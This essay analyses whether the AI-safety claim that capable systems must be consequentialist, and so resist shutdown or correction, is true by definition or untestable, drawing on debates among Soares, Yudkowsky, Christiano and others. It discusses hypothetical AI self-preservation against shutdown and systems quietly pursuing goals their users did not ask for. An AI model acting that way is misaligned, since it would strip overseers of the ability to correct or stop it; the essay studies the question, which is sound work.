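# Is the claim that capable AI must be "consequentialist" true by definition or untestable?

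## What does "consequentialist" mean here, and what is the objection?

In writing on AI safety, a "consequentialist" is a system that chooses actions because it predicts they will lead to outcomes it ranks higher. The term matters mainly in one argument, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, have made in various forms for more than a decade. The argument is roughly that an AI system good enough to carry out very hard projects will have to be a consequentialist, and that a consequentialist will resist people who try to switch it off or change it. We call this the competence argument because it infers how a system will treat the people in charge of it from what the system can do.

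Critics make two objections to the claim that capable AI must be consequentialist. The first is that the claim is true by definition, so it gives no information about the systems people will actually build. The second is that it is a real claim about the world, but no observation could count against it. People often make both objections together, although an argument can be open to just one of them.

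### The word

Most readers will know the word "consequentialist" from moral philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* defines consequentialism as the view that normative properties depend only on consequences. In the best-known version, whether an act is morally right depends only on its consequences, or on those of something related to it, such as its motive.

In the AI sense, "consequentialist" describes how a system picks its actions, whatever the morality of its goals. A machine that ranks possible futures by the number of paperclips they contain, and acts on that ranking, is a consequentialist in this sense, even if a moral consequentialist would find the results appalling. Conversely, a utilitarian may decide by habit and ordinary decency, because working out the consequences takes too long in daily life, and still hold the ethical theory. *‘Consequentialism’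 is being used to mean several different things*, an essay from the effective altruism community, separates these two senses and adds another, which is calculating utilities and probabilities explicitly before making a choice. The competence argument needs only the AI sense.

The fullest definition is in *Consequentialist cognition*, an article on Arbital, a reference site whose AI pages Yudkowsky largely wrote. A consequentialist can predict or guess the outcomes of different actions and has a way to rank those outcomes from worse to better. It searches for actions that it predicts will lead to the better outcomes, then outputs those actions. The article's example is a traveller who isn't fond of airports but goes to one today because she predicts that this will put her in Oxford tomorrow.

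An ordering is not quite enough once the predictions are uncertain. Suppose the traveller can take a coach that will certainly arrive this evening, or a flight that arrives at noon with probability 0.7 and otherwise strands her until the next day. She prefers noon to evening and evening to the next day, but that ranking alone does not settle the choice. She needs numbers. If noon is worth 10 to her, evening 6 and the next day 0, the flight comes to 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, and she should fly. If evening is worth 8, the ranking has not changed but the coach now wins. The quantity she is comparing is expected utility, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

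EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

where *a* is an action, *o* runs over the outcomes, and U is the utility function that assigns the values.

Many things seem to choose actions for their future effects without forecasting those effects. Arbital calls them "pseudoconsequentialist". Natural selection produced spiders whose webs catch flies, though nothing forecast that they would. A program that has learned to play the video game Pong may have no model of what happens if it moves the paddle, and may simply repeat whatever won last time. The close resemblance to real forecasting lasts only while the surroundings stay the same. For example, when humans invented birth control, natural selection did not promptly redesign them to take account of it.

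### A thermostat, a chess program and a traveller

The simplest kind of thermostat is a metal strip that bends with temperature, closing a heating circuit below 20 degrees and opening it above. The room ends up near 20 degrees whether it started at 5 or at 15, even if somebody opens a window for a while. The thermostat therefore reliably brings about one outcome from many starting points, but it predicts nothing and searches through nothing. A warm lamp under it would keep the heating off even while the room froze. The nearest case in Arbital is an air conditioner, which appears there as an artefact chosen because running it will produce cold air. Its designers did the forecasting. On the four-part definition, a thermostat is not a consequentialist, though "pseudoconsequentialist" seems to fit it well enough.

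A chess program that searches many moves ahead meets the definition, and Arbital counts it as a consequentialist over a narrow domain. It predicts replies, scores the resulting positions and plays the move with the best prospects. But the only outcomes it considers are chess positions, which don't include being unplugged, so it cannot plan to prevent that. Defenders of the competence argument generally accept this. In the discussion under the post *Chess bots do not have goals*, a MIRI employee wrote that they had never heard anyone claim that enough optimisation would make even a chess program dangerous.

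The traveller is the clearest case. She forecasts and plans, and her plans cross from one domain to another, which no chess program's plans do. In Arbital's example of such a plan, a chess move wins a tournament, the prize money rents a car, and the car is used to fetch milk. Even the traveller is only partly a consequentialist. In a September 2021 conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky described humans as containing "fragments of consequentialism", and held that what humans do works only to the extent that those fragments approximate real consequentialism.

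| | Predicts, ranks and searches? | Same outcome from many starting points? | Acts to avoid being stopped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | Yes, within the heater's power | No |
| Chess program | Yes, over chess positions | Yes, against weaker opponents | No |
| Traveller | Yes, with lapses | Often | Sometimes |

Whether the thermostat "is consequentialist" depends on which of the first two columns the word refers to. Neither column implies the last one.

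### The competence argument

The argument also uses two further ideas, the first of which is instrumental convergence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) proposed that sufficiently intelligent agents with any of a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, because the same means serve many ends. A system meant to prove theorems and one meant to sell shoes would both achieve less if switched off, so both have a reason to stay on. Gallow, another philosopher, reads Bostrom as counseling humility about what a superintelligence would want, but not about how it would pursue it. By the same reasoning, a system has a reason to keep its present goals, because they are less likely to be achieved if people rewrite them. *Why corrigibility is hard and important*, a post built on the online resources for Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, repeats this point and presents it as neither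 surprising nor new.

The other idea is corrigibility, a term from a paper by Soares, Yudkowsky, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong, announced in MIRI's *New paper* (2014). An AI system is corrigible if it goes along with its creators' attempts to correct it, for instance by shutting it down or changing its preferences, even though a rational agent would by default have reasons to resist. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) lists three reasons for developers to want this: they may have specified the wrong goal, as when a chatbot that aims at users' approval ends up flattering them; the system may have learned something other than the goal they specified; or they may change their minds after deployment.

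With that in place, the competence argument has four steps.

1. Hard tasks require reliably reaching particular outcomes in spite of obstacles.
2. Whatever reliably reaches outcomes in spite of obstacles is a consequentialist.
3. A consequentialist treats an attempt to stop it or change it as one more obstacle.
4. So highly capable systems will resist correction.

Nate Soares's 2023 post *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* sets out the whole chain briefly, using "wanting", in what he calls the behaviourist sense, instead of "consequentialist". He supports the first step by arguing that large engineering projects keep running into surprises, and that a system that switched to a new target at each one would not finish. To finish, it has to find out what went wrong, get around it and return to the original target. At the end of the post, Soares applies this to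 humans trying to shut the system down, whom he calls "just another wrench", meaning one more obstacle for it to get around.

He also makes a separate claim, with what he admits is even less argument, that the target the system pursues need not be the one its developers trained it on or asked for. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, and they ended up wanting good meals and friends who admire them. The claim matters because a system that wanted exactly what its developers wanted, including their freedom to change their minds, would have no reason to resist them.

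### True by definition, or impossible to check

A definitional claim is true because of what its words mean. For example, "Every chess program that wins its games is a winning program" is true however the world turns out, so it predicts nothing, and nobody could use it to decide which program to buy.

An unfalsifiable claim is about the world and might be false, but nobody could find out if it were. One example is "The number of sparrows in Rome on the day Caesar died was even." This is either true or false, but no evidence survives to show which.

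No experiment could refute either a claim that is true by definition or one that is untestable, but the two need different repairs. The claim about winning programs needs a definition of "winning program" that goes beyond winning games, and experiments won't help with that. The sparrow claim is already meaningful, but it needs an observation that would count for or against it.

Step 2 says that whatever reliably reaches outcomes in spite of obstacles is a consequentialist. If that is all "consequentialist" means, the step is true by definition but empty, and the thermostat qualifies. Some critics add that a utility function can be found to fit any behaviour, in which case even odder things may qualify. If the word has Arbital's four-part meaning, the step makes a substantial claim about how things that reach outcomes work inside. Without some restriction that claim is false, since the thermostat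 reaches its outcome without predicting anything. The defender has to say that hard tasks are different, and that nothing could do them in the way the thermostat does its task.

Yudkowsky argued for this in his 2021 conversation with Ngo, where he asked why a book of regulations is so much more unwieldy than a hunter-gatherer. Reality is complicated, he said, so achieving even a simple goal takes complicated behaviour. A rulebook covering every possible observation would need a physically unmanageable number of rules, whereas an intelligence that models its surroundings and searches for actions can work out each response when it is needed. One rule is enough to keep a room heated, but not to carry out an engineering project. This reasoning is a claim about the world, not just about wording, and it could be wrong, for instance if a system can store far more learned responses than a bureaucracy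 can write down.

So the claim is not automatically true by definition, but its defenders sometimes make it sound that way. Later in the same conversation, Ngo asked why a planning system could not be non-consequentialist about the plans it produces, and Yudkowsky answered that this was asking for "nonwet water", as if Ngo had misunderstood a word. Yet within the hour, when Ngo wrote that an AI able to solve difficult tasks would "need to" search in a very general way, Yudkowsky corrected him. He said that very little is necessary across all possible designs, and that his claim concerned what the first such systems are liable to look like. Soares is also ambiguous. He calls the link between long-horizon ability and wanting "almost tautological", and says that to imagine one without the other is to imagine "a contradiction—or at least an extreme surprise". Denying a claim is a contradiction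 only if the claim is a definition or follows from one, whereas a surprise means that a prediction has failed. The more recent *Resources for Chapter 3*, from the website of the 2025 book, has the same ambiguity. It says that building sufficiently impressive AI "will tend to" produce wanting, which sounds like a forecast, but by wanting it means steering reliably towards outcomes and adapting to obstacles, which is a good part of what made the AI impressive.

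One argument can also have both faults at different steps, and fixing one may cause the other. Suppose a defender settles step 2 by definition, so that anything that reliably reaches outcomes counts as a consequentialist. Step 3, that a consequentialist treats an attempt to stop it as an obstacle, is then false as a general statement, because thermostats count and don't resist being switched off. The natural response is to limit step 3 to systems that are capable enough and understand enough about their own situation. On Arbital, the limit is roughly that resistance to shutdown arises from some degree of consequentialism together with some degree of grasping the relevant domains. That sensibly excludes the chess program, which has no model of being unplugged. But unless someone fixes those degrees beforehand, a defender can classify every system that accepts correction as not yet capable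 enough and count every system that resists as confirmation. Step 3 and the conclusion would then be unfalsifiable, and step 2 would still be true only by definition.

Step 2 matters because it is supposed to connect what a system achieves to how it will respond to people trying to correct it. If step 2 is only a definition, developers who learn that a system can finish a year-long engineering project can use the definition to conclude only that the system reliably reaches outcomes, which they already knew from the project. They still don't know whether it will resist when they try to switch it off. Support for an answer has to come from elsewhere, such as how these systems work inside or what they do when someone interrupts them.

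## Does the key word change meaning halfway through the argument?

An argument equivocates when it uses one word in two senses and needs both. In the textbook example, feathers are light, nothing light is dark, and therefore no feather is dark. Each premise is true on some reading of "light", but no single reading makes them both true, so the conclusion doesn't follow. (A crow's feather refutes it anyway.)

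Changing the meaning of a key word partway through an argument is a worse fault than being true by definition. A reader who notices that a step is only a definition can discount it. When the word's meaning shifts, a conclusion about real machines seems as certain as the definition, and readers can easily miss that nothing supports it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made this accusation in 2023, in the comments under the post in which Soares set out the competence argument in terms of "wanting".

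### What Soares means by wanting

*Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* appeared in November 2023, after large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots, had turned out to be useful without seeming to want much. People were taunting those who had expected goal-driven "agents" by asking when they would change their minds. Soares replied that the models of the day were also poor at long tasks full of surprises, such as novel engineering projects or writing a long series of books with plenty of foreshadowing. He saw the missing desires and the missing ability as "more-or-less the same fact", so he thought the people who had expected agents had no reason to change their minds.

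He says an AI system wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it causes that outcome across a wide range of starting setups and despite a wide variety of obstacles. An observer can check this from outside, and he makes no claim about the system's internal states. His example, which he credits loosely to Yudkowsky, is a blender. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples. But if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might well start to talk as though it had goals, even without a theory of the mechanism. This kind of wanting comes in degrees. A chess program has some of it, because it steers the board to checkmate however its opponent plays.

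Under that definition, Soares can fairly call the link between long-range ability and wanting "almost tautological", because finishing a long project means reaching its outcome despite the obstacles.

His separate claim about targets enters in the last step of the post. He expects a system's actual aim to be something like "a tangled web of correlates" of the one its programmers intended. He imagines that the system has left training and is working on bigger problems when its makers find that it is pursuing neither what they trained it to pursue nor what they asked for. They try to shut it down only after that, and so become one more obstacle.

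### Asking for X, then asking for Y

In his reply, Christiano considers a system that gives good answers when asked how to get as much X as possible. He wrote that it is unclear whether such a system wants X in any sense that matters to arguments about AI risk. One way to find out would be to ask it the same question about Y. It might still pursue X, or it might plan just as well for Y, which would show that it has a general skill at working out consequences and that X was just the goal it was first asked about.

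Suppose a town asks an AI system to get a footbridge built across its river. When steel runs short, a flood wrecks the foundations and the contractor goes bankrupt, the system reworks the plan each time and carries on. In June the town asks for a ferry instead. The system could drop the bridge and pursue the ferry just as resourcefully, or it could quietly keep ordering steel for the bridge. Its behavior before June would be the same in both cases, and that behavior shows that it wanted the bridge in Soares's sense.

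Arguments about AI risk, Christiano went on, rely on people being unable to control what the system wants or to test it. If the system wants whatever its latest prompt (the user's written instruction) specifies, people can control what it wants by writing a different prompt. He thought Soares's defenders were joining two claims that don't fit together. The first is that, by definition, a system that achieves a long task wanted to achieve it. The second is that a system that wants something will undermine tests and safety measures. Most of the force of combining them, he wrote, comes from "equivocating between definitions of want".

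Christiano agreed that more powerful systems are more likely to want things in the behaviourist sense. His explanation was that a system that earns high reward in many different contexts is particularly likely to want reward, or something that consistently went along with reward during training. He thought this was "much closer to a tautology" than Soares's version, and that each newly trained language model provides evidence about it. He objected to tying wanting specifically to long tasks, and to calling it a contradiction for a system to be able to do such tasks without wanting things.

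One commenter answered him with an earlier remark by Soares, which applies Yudkowsky's point about rulebooks to plans. A complete plan written in advance for a programme of biological experiments would need a branch for every possible result and every way of rethinking the biology in response. So a useful planner has to keep reasoning as results come in, and people have to make that planner safe, even if they call it an oracle that only answers questions.

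This is a good argument that long projects need continuous planning, but it doesn't show that the planner has an aim of its own. As another commenter replied, people could ask the planner at each point what to do next. That commenter imagined training a system for six-month objectives by having a person review an hour of its work at a time and rate how well its actions seemed to serve the objective. The system might then want only a good rating for that hour, and its hours of work might still add up to the six-month result. The commenter allowed that such a system could perform worse than one trained directly on long-run results. Finding out how much worse would take experiments, because defining "want" can't settle it.

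### The argument written out twice

With "wanting" in place of "consequentialist", the competence argument shortens to two premises and a conclusion.

1. A system that reliably finishes long projects wants things.
2. A system that wants things treats people who try to stop it as an obstacle.
3. So a system that reliably finishes long projects treats people who try to stop it as an obstacle.

"Want" could be meant in the behaviourist sense here. Christiano's remarks suggest another sense, which he didn't name. We will say that a system *independently wants* an outcome if it steers towards that outcome whatever people ask it for.

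| | If "wants" means behaviourist wanting | If "wants" means independent wanting |
|---|---|---|
| Premise 1 | A system that reliably finishes long projects reaches the outcomes of those projects despite many obstacles. **Almost trivial.** | A system that reliably finishes long projects steers towards some outcome whatever people ask it for. **Unsupported.** |
| Premise 2 | A system that reaches the outcomes of its projects despite many obstacles treats people who try to stop it as an obstacle. **Unsupported.** | A system that steers towards an outcome whatever people ask it for treats people who try to stop it as an obstacle. **Almost trivial**, if it understands what being stopped would do. |

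In both columns, the conclusion depends on an unsupported premise. The argument looks strong only if the reader takes premise 1 from the behaviourist column and premise 2 from the other.

If the footbridge system wants the bridge in the behaviourist sense, we know that it got past a steel shortage, a flood and a bankruptcy, but we don't yet know what it will do about the town council. A system that wants the bridge in the independent sense will certainly be trouble for the council. But we have no reason to think the town has such a system, because one that wanted only to do whatever the town currently asked would have built the bridge just as well.

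A commenter found the same dilemma in Soares's chess example. If someone flips the board over mid-game, the program does nothing about it. If the program still counts as wanting to win, then we can't infer from what a system wants how it will behave away from the board. If it doesn't count, then a system can plan many moves ahead without wanting to win.

The slide between columns is easy to make because the behaviourist definition refers to a wide array of starting setups without specifying which. If the town's request can vary between setups, a system that builds a bridge or runs a ferry on request doesn't cause one outcome across them, so it wants neither. If the request is always for a bridge while the weather and the contractors vary, the same system wants the bridge. The definition also doesn't specify which "obstacles" count, so a cancellation by the client may or may not be one. Two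 people could therefore agree about everything the system does and still disagree about whether it wants anything.

Soares is somewhat less guilty of this shift in meaning than Christiano's wording suggests. He doesn't derive resistance from the definition alone, because his closing scene begins with makers who have already discovered that the system is pursuing something they never asked for. The second column requires this independent wanting, and his claim about targets is supposed to supply it. But by his own admission he gives little support for that claim, mainly the analogy with evolution. The human case is some evidence that a selection process can leave a creature with aims other than the one it selected for. That bears on how training shapes aims, but it is little evidence that long tasks require an aim that outlasts the request. Soares applies "almost tautological" to the harmless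 half of his case, but a reader could easily think the phrase covers the dangerous half as well.

### How much can a good record show?

A defender might argue directly for the behaviourist form of premise 2, on the grounds that a system that gets past nearly every obstacle will surely get past people too.

Another commenter, who complained that a trivial claim can have only trivial consequences, suggested a way to make this precise. For a task X, an event is an X-wrench if it prevents weaker systems from achieving X but not stronger ones. A system that achieves X with probability *p* must then overcome every X-wrench it meets, except with a probability of at most 1 − *p*.

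This bound turns out to leave room for correction. Suppose the system completes 95 per cent of its projects and people try to stop 2 per cent of them. It could give way every time, as long as everything else that goes wrong defeats it in no more than 3 per cent of projects. More generally, if people intervene with probability *q*, the system's record shows that it must have overridden some of them only when

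*q* > 1 − *p*

For a system with a success rate of 95 per cent, that means people would have to be trying to stop more than one project in twenty. Even this overstates what the record can show, because a town that cancels a bridge doesn't normally count it as a failure. If developers did penalize the system for every cancelled project, they would be training it to resist cancellation, and that training would explain the resistance without a theory about long tasks.

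Soares would probably say that this treats obstacles as a fixed list, when the system he has in mind is a "robust generalist wrench-remover" that got good at long projects by learning to handle problems nobody had foreseen. In his view, an attempted shutdown is another such problem. A sympathetic commenter spelled out the inference that a system able to handle real-world obstacles in pursuit of a task can also handle people's control measures in pursuit of that task.

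As a claim about ability, this is plausible and worth worrying about. A builder who is good at getting round planning officers could probably get round a client's cancellation too. But most builders stop work when the client cancels. To predict that the AI system won't, we need to know which things it treats as obstacles to get round and which as reasons to stop, and we can learn very little about that from a record of bridges finished on time.

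### Outcome pumps and engines

A version of this problem had come up two years earlier, in the comments on the published transcript of the 2021 conversation between Ngo and Yudkowsky. MIRI researchers were describing consequentialists as funneling history into particular outcomes. Ramana Kumar pointed out in a comment that history goes only one way, so the funnel must be narrowing down possibilities, and he asked whose possibilities they were. They might be in the minds of observers, who judge that things could have turned out differently, or they might be the options the system itself considered before it acted.

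Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that people can recognise a literal funnel by what it does or by its shape. He conceded that they could so far recognise consequentialists only by what they do, because nobody yet knew which physical properties make a system a consequentialist, beyond generalities such as that its steering will roughly obey expected utility theory.

Kumar then gave the two ideas separate names. An outcome pump is anything that reliably brings about a particular outcome from many starting points, whatever goes on inside it. A consequentialist selects actions by their expected consequences, somewhere in its structure or its history. Kumar thought it should be fairly uncontroversial that competent consequentialists are outcome pumps. He took MIRI to be making the more substantial converse claim, that only consequentialists can be outcome pumps. Fires and black holes are counterexamples,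 so the claim would need some restriction, perhaps to pumps that are robust or retargetable (a small change can point them at a different outcome). He also asked Yudkowsky whether agent-like behaviour implies an agent-like architecture.

Yudkowsky declined to use the distinction. He asked Kumar to forget about consequentialists as Kumar had defined them, talk only about powerful outcome pumps, and leave how they pump for later. "Understand the work before understanding the engines," he wrote. Kumar suspected that physicists had historically done the reverse, reaching their concept of work by thinking concretely about many engines.

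The comparison with physics is more favorable to Yudkowsky than Kumar's remark suggests. Sadi Carnot did begin with steam engines, in 1824, but the limit he found applies to every heat engine, however it is built. In modern terms, an engine running between a hot source at absolute temperature *T*₁ and a cold one at *T*₂ can convert at most a fraction 1 − *T*₂/*T*₁ of the heat it absorbs into work. A theory that ignores the insides of engines can still be very informative because it contains a law, and because engineers can measure heat and work without first deciding whether the law is true. Yudkowsky's reply doesn't contain the counterpart for AI, which would be a law connecting how powerfully a system pumps outcomes with how it treats people who interfere.

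His answer does remove one place where the word could change meaning. If the argument is about outcome pumps from beginning to end, nobody has to infer that an outcome pump is a consequentialist. This is a legitimate reply to the charge, but resistance to correction seemed plausible in the first place because we pictured a system that predicts that being switched off would lead to a worse outcome by its own ranking, and acts on that prediction. An outcome pump need not do any of this. Someone who gives up that picture needs another reason to expect powerful pumps to resist, and the argument then rests mostly on the word "powerful".

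In a parenthesis, Yudkowsky also answered the objection that some human once did a similar kind of work without the predicted trouble. He said one has to look at the human engine and its circumstances to see why the trouble didn't appear, and that more general outcome pumps won't reproduce those special features. He may be right, but this is a claim about engines, and he needs it as soon as somebody produces a counterexample. If the details inside humans can explain why they pump outcomes without the expected behaviour, the details inside AI systems might do the same, and we would have to look inside those systems to find out.

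### Can the two questions wait their turn?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher known for forecasting AI progress, defended Soares. He agreed with Christiano that arguments for AI risk depend on people failing to notice and control what the system wants, but he didn't think this failure belonged in the definition of wanting. "One thing at [a] time", he wrote. He proposed first establishing that the ability to do long tasks goes with wanting, then arguing about whether future systems' wants will be transparent and controllable. In his view, a system that wanted whatever its prompt told it to want would be "super safe" but would still count as wanting things.

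Kokotajlo accepted that, by this usage, language models in 2023 already wanted things to a degree, at least when given a suitable prompt and a scaffold, a program that repeatedly queries the model for its next action.

As advice on how to argue, this is right, and anyone who follows it does not equivocate. It also gives Christiano most of what he asked for. If the question of control is left to the second stage, so is the conclusion that a capable system will resist its makers, and nothing established at the first stage supports that conclusion. Soares's post covers both stages in a few paragraphs and ends with the shutdown. One critic in the thread said it would be better just to show people language-model agents achieving goals, and to warn that more competent ones would be scarier if they wanted something at cross-purposes to humans. Kokotajlo answered that this was almost exactly the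 pitch he already gave. That pitch doesn't need the claim that long-range ability and wanting are the same thing.

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, gave reasons to think the answer at the second stage could be reassuring, at least for the agents of 2023. Such an agent's persistence came from prompts and a scaffold that people had written, and they understood why these worked. They could also read the agent's intermediate goals in its written reasoning. He compared such a system to an employee who thinks only about the current assignment and whose manager cares about the long run. But he added that people would lose this assurance if most of an agent's power came from heavy reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for results and so strengthen whatever produced them.

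Kokotajlo, whose research at the time concerned what happens when a system's written reasoning stops faithfully recording its thinking, took up that caveat at once. *Foom & Doom 2*, an essay on why technical alignment is hard, argues more broadly that reinforcement learning is less safe than the initial training on text, and that many reasons for optimism about language models apply less than they once did. If that is correct, independent wanting could become more common as training methods change. That would be a substantive argument, but it would rest on facts about training, and a developer would learn more by asking how a system became persistent than by asking how long its tasks were.

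### One observation with two descriptions

Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI safety, gave the most generous account of what Soares got right, in a review that ended with a vote against the post. (LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, votes each year on which posts have lasted best.) Byrnes imagined two groups noticing that language models don't seem to try hard to accomplish long-range goals on their own. People who worry about catastrophe are relieved, while investors who want an AI that can found and run a company are disappointed and set about fixing it. Every success for the investors therefore gives the first group less reason for relief.

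This defends the near-tautology better than Kokotajlo's ordering does, because it ties it to the empirical fact that companies are paying for persistence. If they get what they are paying for, their AI will by definition be persistent, and nobody will be able to take comfort in the absence of persistence any longer.

The argument doesn't quite reach its conclusion, because the investors want a system that keeps going when a supplier fails, while the other group fears one that keeps going when its owners tell it to stop. Christiano doubted whether these are the same kind of persistence. Byrnes says only that one "might expect" the habit of routing around obstacles to extend to programmers trying to shut the system down.

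He also borrows a joke from the comedian Mitch Hedberg, about a cheese shredder that is equally a sponge ruiner. The joke supports Christiano's side fairly well. The shredder ruins sponges only when somebody puts one in it, and a language model that pursues bridges or ferries on request is similar.

Byrnes listed three ways a system with long-range wants might still not lead to disaster. The system could also want to act with integrity, strongly enough that this wins when the two conflict. Its wants could be built in a way that doesn't make turning on its makers seem attractive in new situations. Or people could avoid building systems that pursue long-range goals by themselves, for example by keeping humans in the loop. He thought all three faced plenty of difficulties, but he complained that Soares had not mentioned any of them. He thought nothing in the post should change the mind of a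 reader who already knew about instrumental convergence, systems learning unintended goals, and the race to build autonomous agents.

### What a near-tautology is good for

A more modest defence, probably closest to what Soares intended, is that a tautology can still correct people. He introduced his point as almost tautological and also as the correct answer to a particular group of people. Someone who plans to drive from Lisbon to Warsaw without crossing a border has made a mistake, and we don't need an experiment to show it. Similarly, someone who expects AI systems to carry out five-year engineering projects but also to give up at the first setback is expecting two things that can't both happen.

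The reply fully answers that person, but Christiano responded that hardly anyone in the real dispute holds that view. People who say that language models turned out not to want things mostly know that a model can pursue an outcome when someone prompts it to. They mean that the models don't seem to care about their own training objective, or to have preferences that stay coherent over time. Kokotajlo accepted that description, but added that a prompt or scaffold might give a model such preferences. He said the description had never conflicted with his views.

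The near-tautology can also explain why the models of 2023 were weak evidence against Soares. He had tied wanting to an ability they mostly lacked, so it was no surprise that they didn't want much. This explanation is sound for behaviourist wanting, but it works for independent wanting only if long-range ability brings independent wanting with it, which is the unsupported premise in the table. The explanation also weakens as AI systems become able to finish longer tasks. Christiano thought this ability had already grown enough by 2023 that people who had expected agents should be changing their minds somewhat, and he asked Soares to name a task that AI systems would not manage until they wanted things.

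## Can any behaviour be described as pursuing an outcome?

Some critics of the competence argument say that every behaviour, however pointless, maximises some utility function. This is true and can be proved in a few lines. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah based his 2018 post *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* on this observation, though Grace (2021) notes that others had made it before him. If "consequentialist" means only "maximises some utility function", then the term applies to every highly capable AI system, but also to inert objects such as doorstops.

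Talk of utility is empty unless somebody specifies what the outcomes are before looking at the behaviour.

### A utility function for a twitching robot

Call the full record of what a system observes and does its history, written *h* = (*o*₁, *a*₁, *o*₂, *a*₂, …), with observations *o* and actions *a*. A deterministic policy π is a rule that gives exactly one next action for every possible record so far. For any such policy, define a utility function over whole histories:

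U(*h*) = 1 if every action in *h* is the one that π gives at that point, and 0 otherwise.

A system that follows π gets a utility of 1 whatever happens. No system can get more than 1, so following π maximises expected utility. A system with any chance of departing from π gets less on average.

Shah's example is a robot that only twitches. Suppose it twitches left, right, right, regardless of what it senses. Of the eight possible sequences of three twitches, the utility function U assigns 1 to left-right-right and 0 to the rest. The robot scores 1 every time, so no superintelligence could outperform it by this measure. If its twitches are random, we can assign 1 to every sequence it might produce, which makes all of them equally good.

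One reader of Shah's post worried that a twitching agent could be dangerous, because a robot can't twitch without power and so might gather resources to protect itself. Shah agreed that a superintelligent system trying to twitch as much as possible would be a threat, but a random number generator wired to some motors isn't trying to do that.

The claim that the robot maximises the number of times it twitches can be tested, and it is false, because the robot lets us take the battery it needs to keep twitching. The same behaviour is consistent with the claim that the robot maximises U, because U rewards only what the robot was going to do anyway. Guarding the battery would depart from π and score 0. If we remove the battery, the robot stops acting, but every action it took before then was the one U rewards.

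Instrumental convergence therefore doesn't apply to every utility function. U is a mathematically valid utility function, but it gives the robot no reason to stay switched on.

### How much does a ranking rule out?

Suppose we decide beforehand that a woman's options are an apple, a banana and a carrot. We offer her each pair once, and she must pick one. There are three pairs with two possible answers each, so her answers can form 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 patterns.

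Three options can be ranked in six ways, and each ranking produces one of those patterns. The other two patterns are cycles, which no ranking fits. In one she picks the apple over the banana, the banana over the carrot and the carrot over the apple, and in the other she does the reverse. So the claim that her choices follow a ranking does rule something out, though only two of the eight patterns. With more options, it rules out a larger share of the possible patterns.

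| Options | Pairs | Possible patterns | Patterns that fit a ranking | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 4 | 6 | 64 | 24 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 120 | 12% |
| 10 | 45 | about 35 trillion | 3,628,800 | about 1 in 10 million |

Someone who compared ten options two at a time and chose by tossing a coin would very rarely give answers that fit a ranking. If a person's answers do fit one, that is evidence that she isn't choosing at random.

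But suppose her choices formed a cycle, and a friend defends her by saying that she never valued apples as such, but valued "an apple when the alternative is a banana" and "an apple when the alternative is a carrot" as two different things. There are now six things to rank instead of three, and each appears in only one of her three choices, so no choice can conflict with another. The friend can rank the three things she picked above the three she turned down, and the same method would work for any of the 8 possible patterns of choices.

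The friend's ranking is also useless as a summary. Shah suggests thinking of utility functions as a compact way to describe choices. Twenty options form 190 pairs, and an ordinary ranking gives the answer for every pair in a list of 20 items. The friend would need a list of 380 items to give the same 190 answers, and she couldn't write it until she had already answered for every pair.

Researchers who train AI systems by reward face a practical version of this problem. The usual kind of reward depends only on the system's present situation and what it does there. Abel and colleagues proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) that some tasks can't be expressed by any reward of that kind. For example, a delivery robot could be asked to keep to the same side in two corridors, whichever side that is. Keeping left in the second corridor would then have to get more reward than keeping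 right if the robot kept left in the first, and less if it kept right. But the reward in the second corridor can't depend on what the robot did in the first, so keeping left there would have to get both more and less reward than keeping right.

The problem disappears if the robot's "present situation" includes a memory of which side it took. But if it includes a memory of everything, Shah's construction applies again, and any policy can be the best one. So behaviour could refute the claim that capable AI systems care only about the state the world ends up in, since a system might consistently care how that state came about. The claim that they care about something in the whole course of events excludes no behaviour, so no behaviour could refute it.

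### What does the money pump prove?

Defenders of the competence argument reply to the friend that going round in circles costs money. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) describes an agent that starts with an apple, pays a penny to swap it for a banana, pays another to swap the banana for a carrot, and pays a third to get the apple back. It ends up where it started, but three pence poorer. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump. The defenders argue that a capable system surely won't let people do this to it, so its preferences will be orderly, and that a system with orderly preferences maximises expected utility.

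The last step relies on a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which concerns preferences between gambles and has four conditions:

- **Completeness.** Given any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity.** If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- **Continuity.** If it prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a good enough chance of A with C as the alternative, but not for a bad enough one.
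- **Independence.** If it prefers A to B, it still does when somebody mixes the same chance of C into both.

An agent that meets all four behaves as if it maximised the expected value of a utility function. People in AI safety often use the term "coherence theorems" for results that are supposed to show that any other agent will throw away something it values.

Bales, a philosopher, sets out the argument with three premises and rejects them all: that a money pump supports each of the four conditions, that advanced AI will avoid money pumps, and that knowing a system maximises expected utility helps us predict what it will do.

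The problem with the first premise is the continuity condition. Suppose an agent would pay a penny to avoid any risk of some disaster, whether the risk is 10 per cent or one in a billion. This may seem foolish, and it violates continuity, but it doesn't lead the agent into a guaranteed loss, because the penny buys a reduction in risk, however small.

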